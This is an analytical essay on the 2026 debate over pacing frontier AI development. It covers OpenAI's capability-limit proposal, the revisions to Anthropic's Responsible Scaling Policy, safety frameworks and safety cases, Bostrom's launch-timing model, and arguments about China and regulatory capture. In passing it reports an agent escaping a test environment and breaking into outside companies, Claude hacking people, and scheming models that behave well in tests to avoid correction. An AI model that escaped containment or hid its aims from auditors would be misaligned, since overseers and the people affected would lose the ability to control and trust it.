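OpenAI still defends gradual release. In April 2026 Altman wrote in *Our principles* that the company had once worried about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He called that worry misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of "iterative deployment". The example shows that caution can be excessive, but the harmlessness of a weak model is little evidence of how a much stronger one will behave.

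OpenAI has never presented gradual release as a reason for going as fast as possible. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that labs would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the possibility of the whole field slowing as it neared recursive self-improvement. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems before going further.

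### What OpenAI said about pacing in autumn 2026

In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). When Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours that developers needed to pace frontier development. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes his promise that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. OpenAI also planned to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic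 and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

OpenAI made a fuller proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

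Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast capabilities grow, while OpenAI proposes to limit how far they can go at each stage. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). So the first threshold should depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing.

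OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better, and a perfect score is 1. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8. Faisal notes that Pachocki, who proposed the measure, concedes that it is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

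The proposal leaves out most of what a binding agreement would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman do not mention a role for government either. They do cite one sacrifice, which is that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an agent escaped a test environment in September. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

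### Being ahead speeds up everyone else

The main objection to Anthropic's strategy is that a careful company at the frontier also speeds up frontier development. Amodei partly concedes this and admits it is in tension with his claim that the race to the top works best for the leading company. He thinks Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly, but that its record supports the overall strategy.

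The strategy therefore reduces risk only if Anthropic's influence on other labs' safety practices outweighs the danger it adds by speeding up development. Suppose that without Anthropic dangerous AI would arrive a year later, and that the extra year of safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 14 percent to 10. If Anthropic takes part and its example cuts the risk from the whole industry by a fifth, the chance is 11.2 percent, which is still higher than it would be without the company. Its example would have to cut the risk by about 29 percent to make up for the lost year. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that Anthropic could improve every lab's practices and still increase the overall risk.

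The claim that others would build powerful AI anyway also becomes less reassuring as Anthropic pulls ahead. A small company that follows its rivals probably has little effect on when new capabilities arrive. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is winning, others might still reach the same capabilities without it, but later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related criticism of the second essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to do both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even the best practices Anthropic is promoting are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission, in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could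 slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence. Amodei answers that the influence is much stronger at the front, which may be true, but he does not estimate how much of it a company loses by coming second.

Mowshowitz's deeper complaint is that Amodei assumes, without really arguing for it, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems. Anthropic's approach makes sense if the same will be true of superintelligence, but if not, spreading its methods more widely would not be enough.

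In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says that leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by claiming that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that can justify building something that threatens everyone's life, but he is confident that anyone who builds it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary. Amodei is trying to change those circumstances with his proposals for legislation. Soares wrote eleven days before the second essay, when he thought Anthropic was doing far less than its leaders' own beliefs required.

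### Has Anthropic given up commercial advantage for safety?

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, challenged the company's record after the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this explanation missed why offering such a bill was wrong. He was not sure the draft was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

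*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out nine criticisms by Calvin and Amodei's public reply. Several of the criticisms were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips and signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. It was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. The dates are a fair defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but they do not show that the spending was compatible with a slowdown or that Anthropic has since changed course.

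Calvin also objected to changes in Anthropic's safety rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy links its models' capabilities to the safeguards they require. The third version dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin said a separate compliance framework was even weaker and put no binding limits on Anthropic's internal use of its models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The changes make his promise to stop harder to rely on, because Anthropic replaced a similar written commitment with its leaders' judgment.

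The other criticisms concerned Anthropic's statements to politicians and the public. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. After the White House brokered an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The last criticism concerned the draft bill. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled all of these better. In his November essay he opposed any broad federal override of state AI laws, which brings his public position on that point much closer to his critics'.

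Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety but hurt its business. It had supported SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and entered a damaging dispute with the US Department of War. He argued that these actions far outweighed Calvin's examples.

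Most of Amodei's examples show that Anthropic was willing to lose money or political favour for the sake of safety, but apart from the Mythos delay, they provide little evidence of how fast it was improving its own models. Calvin's examples of chips, computing power and automated research are directly relevant to that question. The evidence suggests that Anthropic is both unusually willing to make sacrifices and accelerating AI.

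Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real and expensive, and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, which makes those cases weaker evidence of what it would do when it had a choice. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. By late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, so it will also have to defend any future sacrifices to outside shareholders.

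## The view that recklessness lies in missing safeguards, not in speed

Amodei calls development too fast when safety work cannot keep up with it. Taken strictly, that makes speed secondary. A lab may improve its models as quickly as it likes until one can do something the lab named in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The lab then needs safeguards that match the danger, and it is reckless if it continues without them.

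The evaluators now called METR set out this idea in September 2023, proposing that each developer publish the level of capability its current protections can handle and the point beyond which it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish one too. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. California and New York now require large developers to publish these policies, usually called safety frameworks.

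Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away can accept a conditional rule as readily as someone who expects them next year, because the rule requires little of a lab until the capabilities arrive. It also resolves two of the questions drawn from the Model Penal Code. A lab that has written down a threshold and tested for it can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger, and the safeguards it required show which precautions it thought necessary.

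### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a framework works in practice. Under Anthropic's policy, a model would cross the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

In one of the trials described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's report on its safety tests), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans scored an average of 25 percent in the first group and 63 percent in the second. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It decided that it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus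 4, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

The policy required two sets of protections once a model crossed the threshold. The first was meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and included separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block those with weapons content. The second was meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's servers. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. As a precaution, the company put both sets in place when it released the model.

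So the rule did roughly what its supporters hope for, since the protections took effect with the release and not after an accident. The case also shows how much the rule depends on judgment, because Anthropic had to decide how far a better plan on paper was from a working weapon. About a week earlier, the company had also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, called this a quiet weakening of the requirement just before it took effect.

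Where a lab sets the threshold for harm matters as much as how it tests. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 set a much lower threshold. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any such threshold leaves some harm below it. Under the bill, the government could not have blocked a model likely to kill 40 people, and a lab could have released it without breaching the standard.

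### The accusation against xAI

In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Elon Musk's company xAI of recklessness after it released its most capable model, Grok 4, on 9 July without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that this was not about competition. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who backed Coxon fourteen months later, called it "reckless" to launch the model without documenting any safety testing. Maxwell Zeff (2025) reported both statements in TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*.

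Neither man complained about xAI's speed, though it had caught up with much older labs in about two years. Marks accepted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but he argued that they at least did something to assess a model's safety beforehand and wrote down what they found, while xAI did not.

The second half of that charge was weaker than the first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results. If the tests were thorough and the model passed, asking the public to take the company's word was bad practice, but it was not the same as releasing a dangerous model unchecked. Outsiders could not tell which had happened. They had little reason to give xAI the benefit of the doubt, because an earlier version of Grok had posted praise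 of Hitler on X the day before Grok 4's release.

xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It described tests of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, and filters against requests for help with weapons. The card met part of the complaint, but by then anyone who wanted to use the model had had it for six weeks.

Barak's own employer, OpenAI, was open to a milder form of the same criticism. In April 2025 it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That may well have been reasonable, since OpenAI had documented stronger models, but it shows that a company can sometimes avoid the duty to report on a model by classifying it as one that doesn't need a report.

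### Shorter tests and late reports

Other disputes in 2025 were about labs that did test and report, but whose critics thought they tested too briefly or reported too late. Cristina Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Another, who was testing the forthcoming o3, called the new approach "a recipe for disaster".

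Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company's tests were incomplete. OpenAI had said it would create specially trained versions of its models to see how much harm a determined person could do with them, but it had done this only in a limited way, with older and weaker models. Criddle also reported that the company often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

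Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said there was no agreed method for the special training, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released.

The reply about automation is partly right, because a computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, so the number of weeks spent is a poor measure of how much testing took place. But automated tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of. If the GPT-4 tester was right, some of what mattered took people two months to find, and running the known tests faster would not have found it sooner. METR said that it tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release and that more effort might well have drawn out greater capabilities.

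Google's dispute was over the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card. Critics found the card thin, with little about the dangers that Google's own safety framework covers, and Google published a fuller version at the end of April. Google said that the March release had been experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that the documentation would come when the model became generally available.

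In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google answered that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its defence relied heavily on calling the release "experimental", though people could use the model from the day it was released, and the label would not have deterred anyone who meant to misuse it. However, a late report does not add to the danger if the model passed its tests, and nothing in the dispute showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed any.

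These cases differ greatly in seriousness, and the conditional standard helps to rank them. A lab that skips tests for a dangerous capability does not know whether its safeguards are adequate. A lab that tests quickly has some evidence, and one that reports late may have all the evidence it should. But outsiders see only the reports, so they will tend to be equally suspicious of all three.

### When a rival goes ahead

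This view assumes that a lab will follow its own rules even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, but the frameworks make allowances for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google's February 2025 framework has a looser provision, under which Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

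The reasoning behind such clauses works fairly well for misuse but badly for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger, because he needs only one. With loss of control, a lab's model adds its own risk even if a rival is careless. If two labs each run a model with an independent 2 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 4 percent, compared with 2 percent if only one lab runs such a model.

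OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and they would stop it from copying the worst developer, but they still make that developer the reference point. If OpenAI lowered its requirements to just above a careless rival's, a third lab with a similar clause could lower its own to just above OpenAI's, and each could say that its change had added hardly any risk.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. If the company's models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones, whatever its competitors did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the rules. A year later, the second version added a clause much like the one OpenAI later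 adopted. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Billy Perrigo (2026) describes the new terms in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

| | First version, 2023 | Version 3, 2026 |
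|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | Its models outrun the required safeguards | Its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, because the promise to delay applies only when Anthropic is ahead |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | Anthropic must meet them alone | Anthropic lists what it will do alone and, separately, what the whole industry should do |

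Anthropic therefore kept the option of pausing but dropped its obligation to pause alone when a rival is level or ahead. In exchange, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and issue a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. The company will publicly grade itself on the roadmap's goals but is not bound to meet them.

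Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also said that test results had been ambiguous, which often made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had shown little interest in regulation. It added that one company could probably not meet the strictest security requirements without government help, so the old policy might have forced Anthropic to stop over something it could not fix.

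The last of these is a good reason to rewrite a rule, since a promise nobody can keep is of little use. But the critics who call the change a retreat also have a point. The purpose of setting a threshold in advance was to bind the company when stopping would be expensive, and stopping is most expensive when a rival is close behind or ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, praised its emphasis on transparency but said the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Risk reports will give outsiders more information than they had before, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

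Part of the new condition may already be met. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is winning, its leaders would have to accept that it leads. The only open question would then be whether the risk of catastrophe is "significant", which they decide themselves. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction sounds significant in the ordinary sense, but it concerns future systems.

An option between the two versions was possible. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one lab begins alone, on terms it sets itself, while its capability researchers move to alignment and products. If nobody follows, the lab resumes, having lost some weeks or months, much less than it would lose in the open-ended stop that Anthropic feared. Irving also warns that a conditional promise is harder to keep than it looks, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence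 about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A lab's promise to delay if it believes it is in the lead has the same problem.

Anthropic answers the charge of retreat by arguing that governments should impose binding rules. Four months after version 3, Amodei and the company put forward proposals that would have let the US government block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. The proposals covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote, in a passage quoted in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, that release "should be blocked or reversed" if a model does not meet high safety standards. A law would remove most of the excuse about competition from rivals, at least American ones. Congress has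 not passed one, so for now the company would not be stopped by a statute or by its old promise.

### Whether safety cases can set the pace

If a government did take over the decision, it would need a way to judge when a model is safe enough. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators already require safety cases in fields such as nuclear power. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's objections to relying on them. Under the scheme it criticises, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

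Westover's most basic complaint is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while the companies pressed them to approve the models. The likely result is what Westover calls "safetywashing", in which labs carry on as dangerously as before but with a stamp of approval. Complicated cases without clear standards would also make it easy for auditors to favour one company over another.

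*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well only to avoid correction. An auditor who thinks a model is 80 percent likely not to be scheming could still find it very hard to become confident. To reduce the remaining 20 percent doubt to 0.25 percent, the auditor would need evidence about a hundred times likelier to appear if the model were honest than if it were scheming. Good behaviour in tests is far weaker evidence than that, because a capable schemer would behave well in tests too.

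Even a perfect test of whether a deployment was safe would not satisfy Westover. Like Christiano, he worries that a lab with poor security endangers people even if it deploys nothing. Stopping only when a model fails also means braking close to the cliff. Unlike Häggström's driver, Westover's can see exactly where the cliff is, but could still go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected. Other countries would find a promise to stop later hard to believe, and waiting may leave too little time to negotiate. The scheme also gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, because a bad result could halt their work.

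Some of this criticism applies only to a narrow version of the scheme. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment that covers security whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, so it would catch problems well before release. It would not resolve the complaint that the assessments are unreliable. Lifland, Westover's colleague, thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models because he trusts the companies' judgment even less.

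The AI Futures Project would rather limit speed directly, for instance by capping the computing power labs use for AI research or making them wait before using new models in that research. The advantage of such limits is that nobody has to prove a model is safe. The main objection is that they ignore what makes one lab safer than another, which matters if the danger depends heavily on developers' choices, as Amodei argues. Suppose two labs have the same research budget, and one spends a third of it on safety while the other spends almost nothing. A cap that cuts both budgets in half treats the labs alike, although one is far more dangerous, and gives the careless lab more time but no incentive to use it well.

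Speed limits can be evaded too. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that limits on inputs such as computing power are easy to measure but fairly easy to game. He distinguishes them from safety gates, which a lab must pass before it goes further, and from limits on progress itself. He thinks lasting control of the pace would need all three in sequence. He also points out that slower progress has value even if no lab becomes more careful, because it gives legislators and people who defend computer systems time to catch up. On that view, the two-lab example proves less than it seems to, because a cap also benefits everyone outside the labs.

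Westover's argument is about what to do first, and he does not deny that care matters. He says the ideal would be a competent body that weighs all the risks and decides at each point how much research should go on, but that nobody could agree on such a body or write it into law. He wants a cruder limit in place while risk assessment matures. This seems the stronger position if assessment will take years to mature and dangerous models may arrive in months. If dangerous models are further off, or assessment improves quickly, a crude limit would delay useful work for little gain.

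OpenAI tries to combine the approaches by proposing successive limits on capability, each of which labs could pass only once their safeguards were sufficient. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. The score reflects only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay under the limit while its finished models became much more capable.

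Any of these rules also needs someone to check what the labs are running. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to verify how each company uses its computing power, and argue that safety requirements need this almost as much as caps do. Otherwise a lab could hide some of its computers and run them without the required safeguards.

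## The view that slowing down is the greater danger, or that the alarm is misplaced

Most of the people discussed so far think extra time would be worth having if labs or governments could get it safely. Some of their opponents accept that AI will be very powerful, and argue that delay would lead to avoidable deaths, reduce prosperity or give China an advantage. Others doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence, and regard the warnings as hype or as a bid for favourable rules. The two groups often oppose the same laws, but their reasons conflict, since delay does much less harm if AI was never going to transform medicine.

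### What never building superintelligence would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI risk, has made the most detailed argument about the benefits lost by slowing down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

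His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has roughly 40 years left. He supposes that with rejuvenation medicine, everyone would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

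The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same calculation would set the limit at 33 percent. A gamble can also raise life expectancy without being worth taking. Bostrom himself points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Most of those who want to slow down are not proposing to give up superintelligence forever, so the harm from a limited delay matters more to this dispute than the harm from never building it.

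### A break-even calculation for one year

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If successful AI would end all deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, while extinction would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, which is 60 million divided by 8 billion.

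Whether a year's delay could achieve this depends on the size of the initial risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay has to remove about a thirteenth of it. If it is 1 percent, the delay has to remove three-quarters, and if it is half a percent, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay. Hubinger and someone who thinks the risk is close to zero could therefore do the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

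The calculation assumes that AI will end death altogether unless it kills everyone, and that the delay postpones this benefit by a full year. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall to about 0.38 points. The calculation also leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as one that kills millions or leaves people no longer in control, and any other effects of the delay.

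Counting years of life instead of lives can change the threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI cured their diseases without extending the normal lifespan, and each of them gained ten years. People would lose 600 million years of life from a year's delay and 320 billion from extinction, so the threshold would fall to about 0.19 points. But if AI gave everyone 1,400 more years, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as much as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.75.

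Counting future generations changes the threshold much more. If extinction also prevented 100 billion people from being born, and their lives counted equally, the threshold would be less than 0.06 points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective if they made extinction less likely. In his 2026 paper, he deliberately considers only people who already exist.

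*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends that narrower focus. It bases the case for speed on faster medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions of people alive today. It argues that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone demands to know what a decision will do over billions of years, because effects so far away are extremely hard to predict. This is a good objection to most claims about the distant future, but extinction is an exception because its effect on later generations is easy to predict.

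### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is:

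t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, then with Bostrom's death rates it is best to launch immediately at a starting risk of 10 percent, wait about eight months at 20 percent, and wait more than nine years at 50 percent. Very slow progress on safety can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

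These delays are probably too short. Bostrom sets the death rate before the launch at one in 40 a year, so that people have 40 years left on average. But that implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real death rates start lower and climb as a population ages, so fewer people would die in the early years of a delay than in the model. With today's rate of 0.75 percent, the eight-month wait becomes more than eleven years. That is too long, because the people waiting would grow older, but it shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed death rate.

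In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will be most productive once developers can directly test a system capable of AGI. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Christiano and the AI Futures Project want to slow down before that point.

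The value of delaying a system's launch depends largely on whether the system is safe in the meantime. In Bostrom's models the catastrophe comes at launch, though he acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies from a test environment, and a thief could steal a badly protected model before its developer releases it. Pausing after the dangerous system exists offers little protection against either problem.

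Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to military projects or less scrupulous developers, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more sympathetic to a leading lab that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

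Bostrom's surgery analogy fits less well on the question of who decides. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so the people affected do not share a single interest. His calculations do not affect Coxon's objection that a private company has no right to choose for everyone.

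*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who wanted to save their own lives should accept an even larger risk. Better safety techniques might therefore persuade these developers to launch a system they would otherwise have held back. This is a problem for Anthropic's race to the top, because spreading safety techniques would not always make the world safer.

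Häggström's *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, expected others to quote Bostrom's paper as support for going faster in general, although its calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied in the discussion there that he was defending the paper's perspective only as one part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one.

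### The argument from rivalry with China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, argues against slowing down on national security grounds. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months. The argument is that AI will bring great economic and military power, and American rules do not bind Chinese labs. A slowdown at home would therefore give up some of that power without stopping others from building the same systems.

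Amodei shares part of this worry, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But the argument holds only if American speed preserves the American lead. If Christiano is right that the labs' security is weak, faster American research may also help whoever steals it. A pause to improve security could then protect the lead better than another few months of progress.

Anyone making this argument also has to judge how much danger is worth accepting to keep the lead. A misaligned superintelligence built in California could kill Americans as readily as one built in Beijing. Someone who thinks haste adds very little risk will accept that risk to stay ahead, while someone with Christiano's estimates would want a very strong reason to think a Chinese lead would be worse.

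### The White House and the charge of regulatory capture

The Trump administration was unmoved by the warnings of September 2026. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' requests. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump promised that day not to "stifle" the technology and ordered the federal government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

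In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) describes politicians in late October who were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by 2 December.

In September, Sacks argued that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports. This is partly right. Anthropic has since introduced its 14-day wait and delayed its next model, though no law required it to. A lab that slows down alone does risk losing ground, but it can still choose to do so.

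After Amodei's second essay, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. If the rules cost every company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

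Fixed costs often protect large companies, but a law can exempt small ones. Anthropic's proposals in June covered only large developers, so most start-ups would have been exempt. The costs would fall hardest on a challenger just big enough to be covered. Exemptions also carry a risk, because VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

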